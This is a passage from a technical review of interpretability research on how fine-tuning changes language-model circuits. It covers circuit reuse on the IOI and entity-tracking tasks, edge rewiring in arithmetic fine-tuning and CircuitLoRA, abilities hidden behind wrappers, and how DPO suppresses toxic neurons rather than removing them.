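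The researchers chose the heads to patch from the fine-tuned models' circuits, and at least 29 of the 56 Value Fetchers they patched from Goat-7B were not Value Fetchers in the base circuit. So the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain the original heads could produce alone.

Finally, a successful patch doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the patched component's own weights, since its input may have changed instead. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this by copying one component's fine-tuned weights, rather than its activations, into the base model and measuring how much of the difference between the models disappears. A head that only passes on an improved signal should score high on CMAP and low on this test. For instruction following, the weights that helped most were in early layers, while heads in the middle layers gathered the signal and passed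 it on. Testing one component at a time can still miss weight changes that only work together.

CMAP also doesn't reveal what the patched activations represent. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), patching one layer's activations along 16 directions in which the two models differed recovered about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The researchers had first patched only the activations' coordinates in Fourier planes, which describe periodic patterns, but this raised accuracy from 36.3% to just 37.3%.

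### Strengthening, corrupting and restoring the IOI circuit

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small directly on the task they were studying, the Mary-and-John task (IOI). They used 6,360 sentences and searched for the circuit again after different numbers of epochs, from 1 to 100. They measured the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one, which was 3.55 before fine-tuning.

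| Epochs | Whole model | Circuit found at that point | Part due to heads outside the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

New heads accounted for about a fifth of the circuit's performance after one epoch and after three, but less than 2% after 100. The original heads accounted for almost all of the rest, so this is a clearer case of strengthening than the box task.

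Chhabra and colleagues found three changes behind it. Existing name movers attended less to the repeated name and wrote the correct name more strongly. Some new heads took on the same roles as existing ones. Some backup heads became regular name movers, including one whose direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Even the copy suppression heads, which work against the correct answer in GPT-2 small, became stronger.

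The researchers also used a narrower form of CMAP that moves only a head's attention pattern from the fine-tuned model into the base model, which still computes what the head copies. This improved the base model's performance, so at least part of the gain from fine-tuning came from where the heads attend.

They then trained the model on altered sentences. When the sentences ended with the repeated name, as in "John gave a drink to John", the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06 in five epochs. The name movers now promoted the repeated name, and the copy suppression heads switched from lowering the right name's score to lowering the repeated name's. When the sentences ended with a random name that appeared nowhere else in them, the name movers stopped copying, and the heads that had steered them away from the repeated name now steered them away from both names. Training on a third alteration,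 which replaced the second "John" with an unrelated name, had no noticeable effect on the circuit.

Most of the damage was in heads that already belonged to the circuit, although a few heads outside it also contributed. Fine-tuning can therefore reuse a circuit's components without strengthening the original behaviour, and can even make them produce the opposite behaviour.

Further training on correct sentences restored the behaviour and a circuit much like the original, with a faithfulness of 95–96%. The greater-than task gave similar results. The model's preference for later years over earlier ones, measured as a difference in probability, fell from 95% after training on correct examples to −97% after training on reversed ones, then rose to 94% after retraining.

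Chhabra and colleagues call this recovery neuroplasticity, but the model may have just relearned what the retraining data contained, as may also have happened in Ou and colleagues' experiment with earlier training examples. If the corrupted model recovered much faster than a comparable model without the circuit could learn the task, that would suggest part of the old mechanism had survived.

### The choice of tasks

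Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that both studies chose tasks the base model could already do. GPT-2 already gets almost every IOI sentence right, and Llama-7B's accuracy on the box task is far above chance. A model with a working circuit can improve by strengthening it, while a model that fails at the task may need new circuitry. Wang, Hu and colleagues therefore chose arithmetic tasks on which the base models did badly, and found much larger changes in the circuits' connections.

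I think the objection is right, and especially serious for IOI. At a logit difference of 3.55, the model already gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the repeated one. At 26.83, the ratio is more than 400 billion. Most of this increase is extra confidence in answers the model already got right, so there was little reason for fine-tuning to build another mechanism.

The box task has a different problem. Accuracy improved considerably, but the arithmetic models never trained on boxes. Their training didn't reward building a new circuit for that task, so finding one would have been surprising. Any improvement had to come from mechanisms that arithmetic also uses or affects.

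Chhabra and colleagues tested more general training data and found that strengthening isn't automatic either. The logit difference on IOI was 5.39 in a GPT-2 model trained to follow instructions and 4.5 in one trained on mathematical text, but 3.46 in one trained on Wikipedia text, slightly below the original model's.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that researchers could study a mechanism in a fine-tuned model to learn how the base model attempts a task it does poorly. This assumes that fine-tuned models also reuse the base model's mechanism on such tasks, which their experiment doesn't test. They present their work as a case study of one task and three fine-tuned models.

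### Newer models and other tasks

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports reuse in some cases and contradicts it in others. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. One test asked whether statements were true, including negated ones. Simple classifiers could tell almost perfectly from every model's activations whether a statement was true, yet several base models answered badly, and post-training corrected them. This extends the case for reuse to a task that some base models failed, because their activations already contained the information they needed. However, in all four models that Laubrock traced in detail, the correction came partly from changes in how the model represented the statement, as well as from changes in how it used that information. The changes in representation contributed strongly in one of the four.

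Being able to read the same information from a model's activations throughout post-training doesn't prove that the mechanism has stayed the same. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied addition in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Classifiers could identify the carried digits about equally well after SFT and after the final RL stage. But across 64 pairs of problems, patching in activations from the problem with the opposite carry never made the model give the full answer expected from that change. The model may not use the information in the form the classifiers detect, or the patch may have been in the wrong place.

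The clearest contrary result comes from *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which examined models after SFT and a form of RL on mathematics. It reports "reasoning heads" that were negligible in the base model but became critical after post-training, and suggests that how much circuits reorganise depends on the task and the training method. These heads would be strong evidence of new circuits if they also had no backup role in the base model. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, report that models follow misleading cues through a mechanism from pre-training that post-training adjusts.

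Some researchers now base training methods on reusing a model's existing components. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025) locates the components behind correct mathematical reasoning and updates only those. If this works, it would show that strengthening existing components can be enough, but ordinary fine-tuning can also change the rest of the model.

Entity tracking would be worth testing again in newer models, with boxes whose contents change. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) describes a small circuit of attention heads that updates such information in Gemma and Llama models. The information is in both the queries and the keys of these heads in the Gemma models, but mainly in the keys in the Llama models. Running each base model's circuit inside its fine-tuned versions would show whether Prakash and colleagues' result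 depends on the model family or on the simpler version of the task.

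## Arithmetic: fine-tuning on tasks the model fails

The main evidence that fine-tuning rewires circuits comes from arithmetic. Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models on problems the models mostly got wrong and extracted circuits throughout the run. The circuits kept most of their nodes, but many of the edges between them changed.

### Five tasks and eleven checkpoints

Most of the experiments used Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers. The researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA on one task at a time:

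| Task | Example | Change in the corrupted prompt | Base accuracy | Accuracy after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 61 − 45 = | The operation | 47% | 97% |
| Multiplication and division | 26 × 15 = | The operation | 40% | 96% |
| Number sequences | 26, 66, 106, 146, | One term | 16% | 93% |
| Least common multiple | LCM(189, 84) = 756, LCM(200, 400) = | The numbers or the conditions | 19% | 93% |
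| Linear functions | y = 5x + 201; for x = 1, 2, 3, 4, y = 206, 211, 216, | The constant | 32% | 99% |

The last column is for the largest LoRA matrices they tested. Addition and subtraction also had harder versions, and the base model got only 10% right with numbers up to 500.

Each dataset had between 2,000 and 5,000 problems. Four-fifths were used for fine-tuning, and the rest for measuring accuracy and finding circuits. The runs were short, with about 250 updates for addition and subtraction up to 100 (two passes through 4,000 problems, with 32 problems per update).

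The researchers extracted a circuit from the base model and from ten checkpoints of the run. They kept the top 5% of edges by EAP-IG score, compared with Hanna and colleagues' 1–2%, because the new tasks were harder and the model was larger. On most tasks, faithfulness was above 80% for the base model and every checkpoint. For addition and subtraction up to 100, the base model's circuit had a faithfulness of 77.5%.

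### The change rate

To measure how much a circuit changed during fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues defined a change rate:

Δ_S = (1/n) Σ (Δs_{t→t+1} / S₀) × 100%

Here S₀ is the number of edges in the base model's circuit, Δs is the number that change between checkpoint t and the next one, and the sum runs over all n steps between checkpoints. The same formula works for nodes.

Suppose the base circuit has 50 nodes and 1,000 edges. If 300, 200 and 100 edges enter or leave the circuit over three steps, the average is 200 per step and the edge change rate is 20%. If 5, 4 and 3 nodes enter or leave over the same steps, the average is 4 and the node change rate is 8%, so edges change 2.5 times as fast as nodes.

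In the real experiments, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes on addition and subtraction, sequences, and least common multiples. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, edges changed mostly in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed.

The number of changes per step fell as accuracy improved, which Wang and colleagues interpret as the circuit converging. But weights usually change less towards the end of a run anyway, because the errors are smaller and the learning rate is often lower.

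A high change rate also doesn't mean that the final circuit is very different from the first. If the invented circuit always has 1,000 edges, the three steps replace 150, 100 and 50 of them. The second and third steps could restore the 150 edges that the first removed, so the final circuit would be the same as the base circuit. They could also replace other original edges, leaving 700 of the 1,000. The change rate is 20% in both cases. Diagrams of the real circuits before and after fine-tuning show many added and removed edges, so some of the changes lasted.

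### What faithfulness means when the answer is wrong

A faithful circuit reproduces what the whole model does, including its mistakes. If the base model outputs 14 for 61 − 45, a faithful circuit should also favour 14. That circuit might only detect a subtraction problem and produce a number of roughly the right size, while the fine-tuned model's circuit actually subtracts. Comparing the two would then mix changes in how the model subtracts with the change from guessing to subtracting. Only the first kind of change is clearly rewiring, because the second may require a new circuit.

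The formula for faithfulness adds another problem. Wang and colleagues define it as

1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M)

where F(M) is the whole model's performance and F(C) is the circuit's. Unlike Hanna and colleagues' formula, this one doesn't subtract the model's performance on corrupted prompts. Suppose a weak model scores 0.30 on clean prompts and 0.25 on corrupted ones, and its circuit scores 0.25. The circuit is no better than the corrupted run, so Hanna and colleagues' formula gives a faithfulness of zero. The formula above gives 83%.

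It's unclear how much this affects the published figures. Wang and colleagues base F on Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, but they don't specify which distributions they compare.

Extracting circuits using only problems that the base model already solves would reduce both issues. For addition and subtraction up to 100, nearly half the problems would remain. If the edges changed as much on these as on the rest, the case for rewiring would be stronger, since the model would be solving the same problems correctly through different connections.

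### Why the nodes may look stable

A node stays in the circuit if at least one of its edges is among the top 5%. Many nodes are likely to meet this condition because the graph has so many edges. A graph of Pythia-1.4B built the same way as the 32,491-edge graph for GPT-2 small would have 410 nodes and about 231,000 edges. A 5% circuit would then have about 11,600 edges, or 28 for every node in the model.

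Suppose a node has ten edges in the circuit, and each has an independent 20% chance of dropping out before the next checkpoint. The node would lose two edges on average, but the chance that it loses all ten, and so leaves the circuit, is about one in ten million. Real edges don't drop out independently, but in circuits this large, edge sets will generally change more than node sets whatever fine-tuning does.

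This is probably only part of the explanation. The node change rate was still a third to a half of the edge rate, so a fair number of nodes must have had few edges in the circuit. A useful baseline would be to randomly replace the same number of edges near the cut-off and count how many nodes enter or leave the circuit. If edges again changed two to three times as fast as nodes, the ratio would not be evidence of how the model learns arithmetic.

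The arithmetic results differ less from the entity-tracking results than they first seem to. For entity tracking, Prakash and colleagues compared attention heads and found that most of the old ones reappeared after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also found that most nodes stayed. They reached a different conclusion mainly because they counted edges as well.

### The robustness score and the missing noise baseline

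Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuits were stable at a single checkpoint. They altered between 10% and 90% of the prompts, for example by changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15 or plus to minus, and extracted the circuit again. The robustness score is the Jaccard similarity between the edges of the original and new circuits. It was much higher for the pre-trained and fine-tuned models than for a model with random weights.

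This shows that the base model's circuits aren't arbitrary. But robustness can be high even when the model can't do the task, as reuse can be in the early OLMo-2-1B checkpoints.

The researchers don't compare the change rates with the robustness scores, which could have served as a noise baseline. Suppose the score is 0.80 after they alter 10% of the prompts. Two circuits of equal size with a similarity of 0.80 share 89% of their edges, so altering the prompts replaced 11% of the edges. If the change rate counts both removed and added edges, this is a change of 22%. The average change between checkpoints in the invented example above was 20%, so it would be no larger than the effect of altering a tenth of the prompts.

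The researchers probably used the same held-out problems at every checkpoint. If so, the changes came from the weights, but many of them could still involve unimportant edges near the cut-off.

### Using the circuit to guide LoRA

If the changing edges matter for learning, the layers that contain them should be good places to give a model more freedom to change. Wang and colleagues tested this with a method they call CircuitLoRA. LoRA's added matrices have a rank, which limits how complex a change they can make, and a higher rank requires more trainable parameters. CircuitLoRA works in three steps:

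1. Fine-tune the model once and compare the circuits from before and after.
2. Add up the changes in edge scores for each layer and select the five layers that changed most.
3. Start again from the base model, with rank 32 in those five layers and rank 8 in the others.

The researchers compared this with ordinary LoRA at rank 16 and with a version that gave the higher rank to five random layers. CircuitLoRA trained 0.72% as many parameters as the full model has, compared with 0.88% for ordinary LoRA. Accuracy was the average of five runs:

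| Task | Ordinary LoRA | Five random layers | CircuitLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 96.7% | 95.7% | 96.9% |
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 78.4% | 77.5% | 82.7% |
| Addition and subtraction up to 500 | 68.3% | 63.7% | 70.6% |
| Multiplication and division | 95.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Number sequences | 83.4% | 81.7% | 92.2% |
| Least common multiple | 91.2% | 90.4% | 92.6% |
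| Linear functions | 97.3% | 97.7% | 99.4% |

Across these tasks and two more versions of addition and subtraction, CircuitLoRA beat ordinary LoRA by an average of 2.46 percentage points. The sequence task accounts for about 40% of the total gain, and without it the average is 1.7 points. A larger CircuitLoRA, with ranks of 64 and 32, beat ordinary LoRA at rank 32 by only about 1.2 points.

The comparison with random layers is more useful because the number of trainable parameters is the same. CircuitLoRA scores about 4 points higher on average. However, it also used different learning rates in the selected layers. On sequences, where it gained most, the rate in those layers was twice the rate elsewhere. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted the rates in the random layers too, so the choice of layers may not explain the whole difference. The method also requires a complete fine-tuning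 run to find the layers, which makes a small gain less attractive.

The same idea helped on two-step problems such as (43 − 7) × 21, of which the base model solved 0.9%. CircuitLoRA reached 67.2% with the circuit for the two-step task and 65.5% with the combined circuits for the two separate steps. With random layers, accuracy was 62.3%. The combined circuit shared 470 of its top 1,000 edges with the two-step circuit. But the circuits for the separate steps shared 357 with each other, so much of the overlap may come from edges the model uses for all arithmetic prompts.

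This is the only task in the study that the base model almost completely failed, so it would have been a particularly good test of whether fine-tuning builds a new circuit. The researchers measured how useful the circuits were for training, but didn't report how the two-step circuit changed between checkpoints.

### How strong the case for rewiring is

The result held across several models and fine-tuning methods. Edges also changed faster than nodes when Wang and colleagues updated all the weights, and when they used AdaLoRA, which varies the rank between matrices, or IA3, which only rescales some activations. The same was true on addition and subtraction in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. Together with the CircuitLoRA results, this makes it unlikely that the edge changes are all noise.

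But all these runs used the same way of counting nodes and edges, so they could share the same bias. The circuits changed less with IA3, which has fewer parameters to train, and most in OPT-6.7B, the largest model. Both patterns could reflect how much the weights changed or how large the graph was. Fine-tuning on unrelated text would help separate these effects from those of learning arithmetic.

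The most important missing test is to run the base circuit's edges inside the fine-tuned model. If those edges failed but new edges between the same nodes succeeded, that would be direct evidence of rewiring. Some important connections probably changed, but Wang and colleagues haven't established that the fine-tuned models use new circuits.

### From left-to-right generation to masked diffusion

A more drastic form of further training produced larger changes, in nodes as well as edges. Most language models are autoregressive, which means they generate text from left to right, with each token drawing only on earlier ones. A masked diffusion model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Developers can turn an autoregressive model into a masked diffusion model by training it further, which takes less compute than training one from scratch.

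Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two such pairs of 7-billion-parameter models: Qwen2.5 with Dream, and Llama-2 with DiffuLLaMA. To partly avoid the problem of wrong answers, they extracted circuits only from examples that both models in a pair solved, using 500 per task. For each model, they kept the 1,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores.

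They also measured how deep in the network the circuit was concentrated. If A_l is the total importance of the components in layer l, the circuit's centre is at

Σ l·A_l / Σ A_l

For example, if a quarter of the importance is in layer 4 and the rest is in layer 20, the centre is at layer 16.

The four tasks were the Mary-and-John task (IOI), greater-than, Countdown and filling in missing phrases. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into a calculation that reaches a target.

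| Task | Edge similarity, Qwen pair | Centre, Qwen to Dream | Edge similarity, Llama pair | Centre, Llama to DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.193 | 17.5 to 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 to 19.8 |
| Greater-than | 0.290 | 18.7 to 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 to 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 to 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 to 5.3 |
| Missing phrases | 0.225 | 13.7 to 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 to 3.9 |

On Countdown, the Qwen pair shared only about 16 of their 1,000 edges. Kong and colleagues conclude that training preserves more of the old computation on tasks the model can solve from left to right, and reorganises more when the answer depends on the whole text. The shifts in depth support this conclusion well. On Countdown and missing phrases, the centre moved 9 to 12 layers earlier in both pairs, and the result hardly changed when they resampled the prompts. The edge similarities support it less well, since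 the Qwen pair shared more edges on missing phrases than on IOI.

Although the circuits had low similarity, the edges they shared were important. On IOI, removing the shared edges cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of other edges left it at 92.4%.

The 100 highest-scoring nodes also changed. Their similarity for the Qwen pair was 0.105 on IOI, even lower than that of the edges, and 0.093 on Countdown. Nodes can therefore look much less stable in a circuit that includes only the most important ones than in a large 5% circuit.

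We can't tell from these models what ordinary fine-tuning does. The conversion changes the training objective, the data and the direction in which attention can move information, and Kong and colleagues stress that they can't separate the effects. They also compared only the first and last models in each pair, so we don't know the order of the changes.

### When the same task needs fewer edges

A fixed circuit size can exaggerate rewiring if fine-tuning concentrates a task on fewer edges. *Circuit Condensation* found smaller circuits in 24 of 32 combinations of task and model, and ordinary LoRA fine-tuning roughly halved circuit size. If a task needs 5% of the edges before fine-tuning and 2.5% afterwards, a researcher who keeps the top 5% both times fills half of the second circuit with edges the task doesn't need. Those edges could change from checkpoint to checkpoint without affecting the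 answer.

The tasks in *Circuit Condensation* were IOI, subject-verb agreement, repeated patterns and completing descriptions of computer code. The models could mostly do these already, so the same halving of circuit size may not occur in arithmetic. Fine-tuning also raised the models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 37% on a mixed set of test texts. The fine-tuning that shrank the circuits may therefore have weakened other abilities.

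The paper proposes a training method designed to make circuits smaller. It repeatedly removes the least important edges, then trains a LoRA adapter to reproduce the original model's output using the remaining ones. It accepts a removal only if accuracy on the task and perplexity on other text stay within set limits. The final circuits were smaller than those from a standard search in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Without changing any weights, the same procedure produced larger circuits in 29 cases.

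Most of the edges that survived were already in a standard circuit from the original model, which contained all of them in the median case. Training greatly changed the circuit's size but still relied on connections that were already important. A low Jaccard similarity between the two circuits would therefore mostly reflect their difference in size rather than rewiring.

### Predicting the fine-tuned circuit

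If fine-tuning changes circuits in a regular way, it should be possible to predict the result from the base model. *Beyond Static Interpretability* attempts this by making a very small update and extrapolating from it. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model for one epoch on 1% of the data, at 1% of the normal learning rate. This gives a direction, Δθ, in which the weights start to move. They then estimate each component's importance after full fine-tuning as

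E(θ) + ½[S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

where θ stands for the base model's weights, E is the component's current importance, S is the rate at which its importance changes as the weights change, and K sets how far to extrapolate.

Suppose a model has a single weight of 1, and a component's importance is the square of that weight. If the small update adds 0.1 and K is 10, the predicted final weight is 2. Importance changes by 2 per unit of weight at the start and 4 at the end, an average of 3. The weight grows by 1, so the predicted importance is 1 + 3 = 4, which is exactly the square of the final weight. In a real model, the rate won't change so evenly and the weights won't move in a straight line, so the result is only an estimate.

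The researchers tested the predictions on Mistral-7B, treating each weight matrix as a component. On four tasks, including IOI, 28–36% of the 50 components they predicted to be most important were among the top 50 in the fully fine-tuned model. The overlap for the base model's own top 50 was 18–24%, so the prediction was better than assuming no change, but it still missed about two-thirds of the components. The researchers chose the range of K by comparing predictions with models they had already fine-tuned, so the prediction wasn't made entirely in advance.

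When the researchers trained only 20% of the model's weights on arithmetic, accuracy was 44% with randomly selected weights, 56% with the weights most important in the base model, and 99% with the weights they predicted would become important. The weights that matter before fine-tuning may therefore be a poor guide to which ones need to change.

The arithmetic test was multiple-choice, however, with seven lettered options, some of them nonsense strings. Random guessing would score 14%, but the base model scored near zero, so it probably wasn't answering with a letter at all. Fine-tuning may have taught it the answer format more than arithmetic. Researchers who study tasks that a base model fails should check whether it lacks the skill or the answer format, since learning the format may change the model very differently from learning to calculate.

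### Reusing an addition circuit for subtraction

Small networks let researchers study how a model learns a new operation when its old algorithm is known. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 until they had grokked it, then fine-tuned them on subtraction. Subtraction can use the same sines and cosines as addition, but the minus sign in the trigonometric identity becomes a plus. The network can therefore keep its representations of the two numbers, but has to combine them differently.

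The researchers varied how many neurons carried out the addition. They measured this with an effective neuron count, (Σa)² / Σa², where a is the size of a neuron's outgoing weights. If three neurons have outgoing weights of size 1 and a fourth has none, the count is 9/3 = 3. Ordinary training gave a count of about 154 out of 256 in the first hidden layer. When the researchers rescaled the training signal so that each neuron received the same amount, the count rose to 254, but the network used the same algorithm.

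They then counted the epochs of fine-tuning needed to reach 90% accuracy on new problems:

| Starting point | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated addition circuit | 640 | 1,800 |
| Distributed addition circuit | 1,540 | 1,940 |
| No previous training | 1,410 | 1,200 |

Learning addition first helped the network learn subtraction only if the addition circuit was concentrated. Much of the advantage came from neurons that addition barely used. When Sager and colleagues removed these neurons before fine-tuning, which didn't affect addition, learning subtraction took 1,204 epochs instead of 652. The extra 552 epochs account for about two-thirds of the difference between concentrated and distributed circuits in that experiment. The network seems to have kept useful parts of the old circuit and used spare neurons to combine them in a new way.

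The amount of new circuitry depended on the task. When the new answer was a relabelling of the old one, such as adding 7 to every sum, the networks learned 2.3 to 6.6 times faster than from scratch, and spare neurons gave no consistent advantage. Multiplication doesn't use the same sines and cosines as addition, and previous training on addition made it slower to learn.

Language models may not have as many spare neurons. In a 30-million-parameter language model, Sager and colleagues found that 24% of the MLP neurons were nearly unused after training with the Adam optimiser and L2 regularisation. With AdamW, which is commonly used for language models and applies the penalty on large weights separately from the gradient, only 0.9% were. If larger models are similar, fine-tuning them on a new operation would mostly have to change neurons that other tasks already use.

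## Old abilities after fine-tuning: hidden, bypassed or lost

Fine-tuning on one task often makes a model worse at others, but a lower score doesn't show what happened inside the model. The old circuit may still compute its answer while a later component overrides it. The model may have stopped activating the circuit, or training may have damaged the circuit's weights, as seems to have happened to the stored facts in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments. The difference matters because an ability that is only hidden could return after a little further training, even training for an unrelated purpose.

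### Counting one letter by counting another

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose abilities they had chosen. In the main experiment, they trained a transformer on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. Special tokens specified the task for each string, such as counting how often "a" occurred in the last 40 letters. They then fine-tuned the model to count only "b".

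Depending on the run, up to 100% of the fine-tuning strings contained exactly one more "b" than "a". A model can get these strings right by counting "a" and adding one, without learning to count "b". A test string with 12 a's and 20 b's reveals this shortcut, because a model that uses it answers 13 instead of 20.

Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If f is the old ability, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is a small transformation in a few components, often in the later half of the model. Here f counts how many times "a" occurs, and g adds one. The fine-tuned model now fails at the original counting task, although it still computes the correct count before g adds one.

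Whether the model used the shortcut depended on its pre-training. When only 0.1% of the counting examples in pre-training involved counting "b", the fine-tuned model did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. When 30% did, it learned to count "b" properly as long as some of the fine-tuning strings lacked the shortcut, and it lost less of its ability to count "a".

To find the wrapper, the researchers took models that had rarely counted "b" in pre-training and, after fine-tuning, searched for the neurons whose removal most improved counting of "a". In models fine-tuned at a hundredth of the average pre-training learning rate, removing 5–15 neurons restored the old ability and made the models worse at counting "b". This is strong evidence for a wrapper, since deleting so few neurons is unlikely to create an ability to count.

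They also trained linear classifiers to read the number of a's from the residual stream after each layer. In most cases, the classifiers worked about as well as in the original model, but they worked less well when the learning rate was ten times higher and the model had rarely counted "b" before. They succeeded partly because of the experiment's design, since a model that uses the shortcut still has to compute the number of a's.

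Finally, they trained the fine-tuned models to count "a" again and compared them with a model that had learned to count "b" in pre-training and was learning "a" for the first time. Chhabra and colleagues' recovery experiment on the Mary-and-John task had no such comparison. The comparison model reached perfect accuracy only at the higher learning rate, after about 4,500 iterations. The fine-tuned models recovered in 100 to 1,000 iterations if they had often counted "b" in pre-training, and in about 3,000 if they had rarely done so.

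The old ability therefore returned faster than a new one could form, but the advantage was smallest in the models with the clearest wrappers. Relearning speed and pruning seem to measure somewhat different things, because a wrapper of a few neurons can be easy to prune but slow to train away, especially at a low learning rate.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers wrote a counting program and compiled it into a transformer's weights, so they knew the original mechanism exactly. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, the model still attended to "a" when it had to count "b". The attention pattern changed only when the learning rate was higher and the shortcut was absent.

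These experiments show that fine-tuning can hide an ability almost completely, but they don't show how often it does. Training with the shortcut favored keeping the old computation, and ordinary fine-tuning data may not contain a similar shortcut.

### Removing twists from stories

Jain and colleagues repeated some of the tests on models that write simple English stories. They fine-tuned the models in three ways to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The comparison model had never seen stories with twists. A classifier based on GPT-3.5 judged whether each story contained one. These are the results for the higher learning rate:

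| Model | Twists before retraining | After 30 iterations | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering with randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering with "mix and match" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Filtering with randomisation gives the fairest comparison because only this method reduced twists to the comparison model's level. With the other two methods, the models still wrote a fair number of twists, so their quick recovery is less surprising.

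The percentages are also imprecise. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories. If so, 56% against 31% is nine stories against five. The loss curves are better evidence. During retraining, the fine-tuned models' loss on stories with twists fell within 30–300 iterations to a level the comparison models never reached.

### Toxic language after DPO

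Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their models without any penalty for moving away from the original. DPO has one built in. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, its loss is

−log σ(β · [log(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − log(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋))])

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes. If the model has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the term in square brackets is log 4, or about 1.39. The loss rewards changes relative to the original model, and once the two answers are far enough apart, there is little pressure to change further.

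In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic and examined what happened to the components that produce toxic text. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each. As in the key-value account of factual recall, each neuron has a key vector and a value vector.

The researchers trained a linear classifier on about 560,000 online comments to find a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to toxicity. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest to that direction, many of which raise the scores of insults and swear words. On 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, while DPO lowered it to 0.208.

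DPO left the toxic value vectors almost unchanged. All of the model's weight vectors still pointed in nearly the same direction as before (cosine similarity above 0.99). But the toxic neurons activated less because the earlier layers now added an offset to the residual stream.

Suppose a toxic neuron's key has a dot product of 2 with the residual stream. With GPT-2's activation function, GELU, the neuron writes about 1.95 times its value vector. If the offset lowers the dot product to −1, the neuron writes about −0.16 times that vector. Its key and value haven't changed, but it no longer promotes toxic words.

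The offset comes from tiny changes in thousands of value vectors. Most of these vectors moved in the opposite direction to the offset. GELU also explains this, because it gives inactive neurons a slightly negative output, which reverses the effect of the vector's change. If a neuron's output is −0.1 and its value vector moves by −0.01 along the offset's direction, the neuron adds 0.001 to the offset. Four thousand such neurons would add 4.

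When Lee and colleagues made the toxic neurons in the DPO-trained model easier to activate, toxicity returned to about its original level and general language performance stayed the same. The neurons can therefore still cause toxic text. This doesn't show that DPO reduces toxicity mainly by avoiding them, since making toxic neurons more active would probably increase toxicity in any model that has them.

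### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this directly, with Lee as one of the co-authors. They took the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity in each of four models and set their activations in the original model to their average values after DPO. In GPT-2 medium, toxicity fell from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO itself lowered it to 0.210. The toxic neurons therefore accounted for 0.080 of a reduction of 0.335, or 24%. (These scores come from a different toxicity classifier, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.)

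| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% | 0.138 |

DPO slightly changed the activations of nearly all MLP neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of these neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, and the rest contributed more. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether their value vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO. Patching all four groups reproduced most of DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma and exceeded it in the other two models.

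The patching result is less informative than it looks because the researchers selected neurons by the change they were trying to explain. The four groups together contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, which is more than half of all MLP neurons, and exclude those whose contribution rose.

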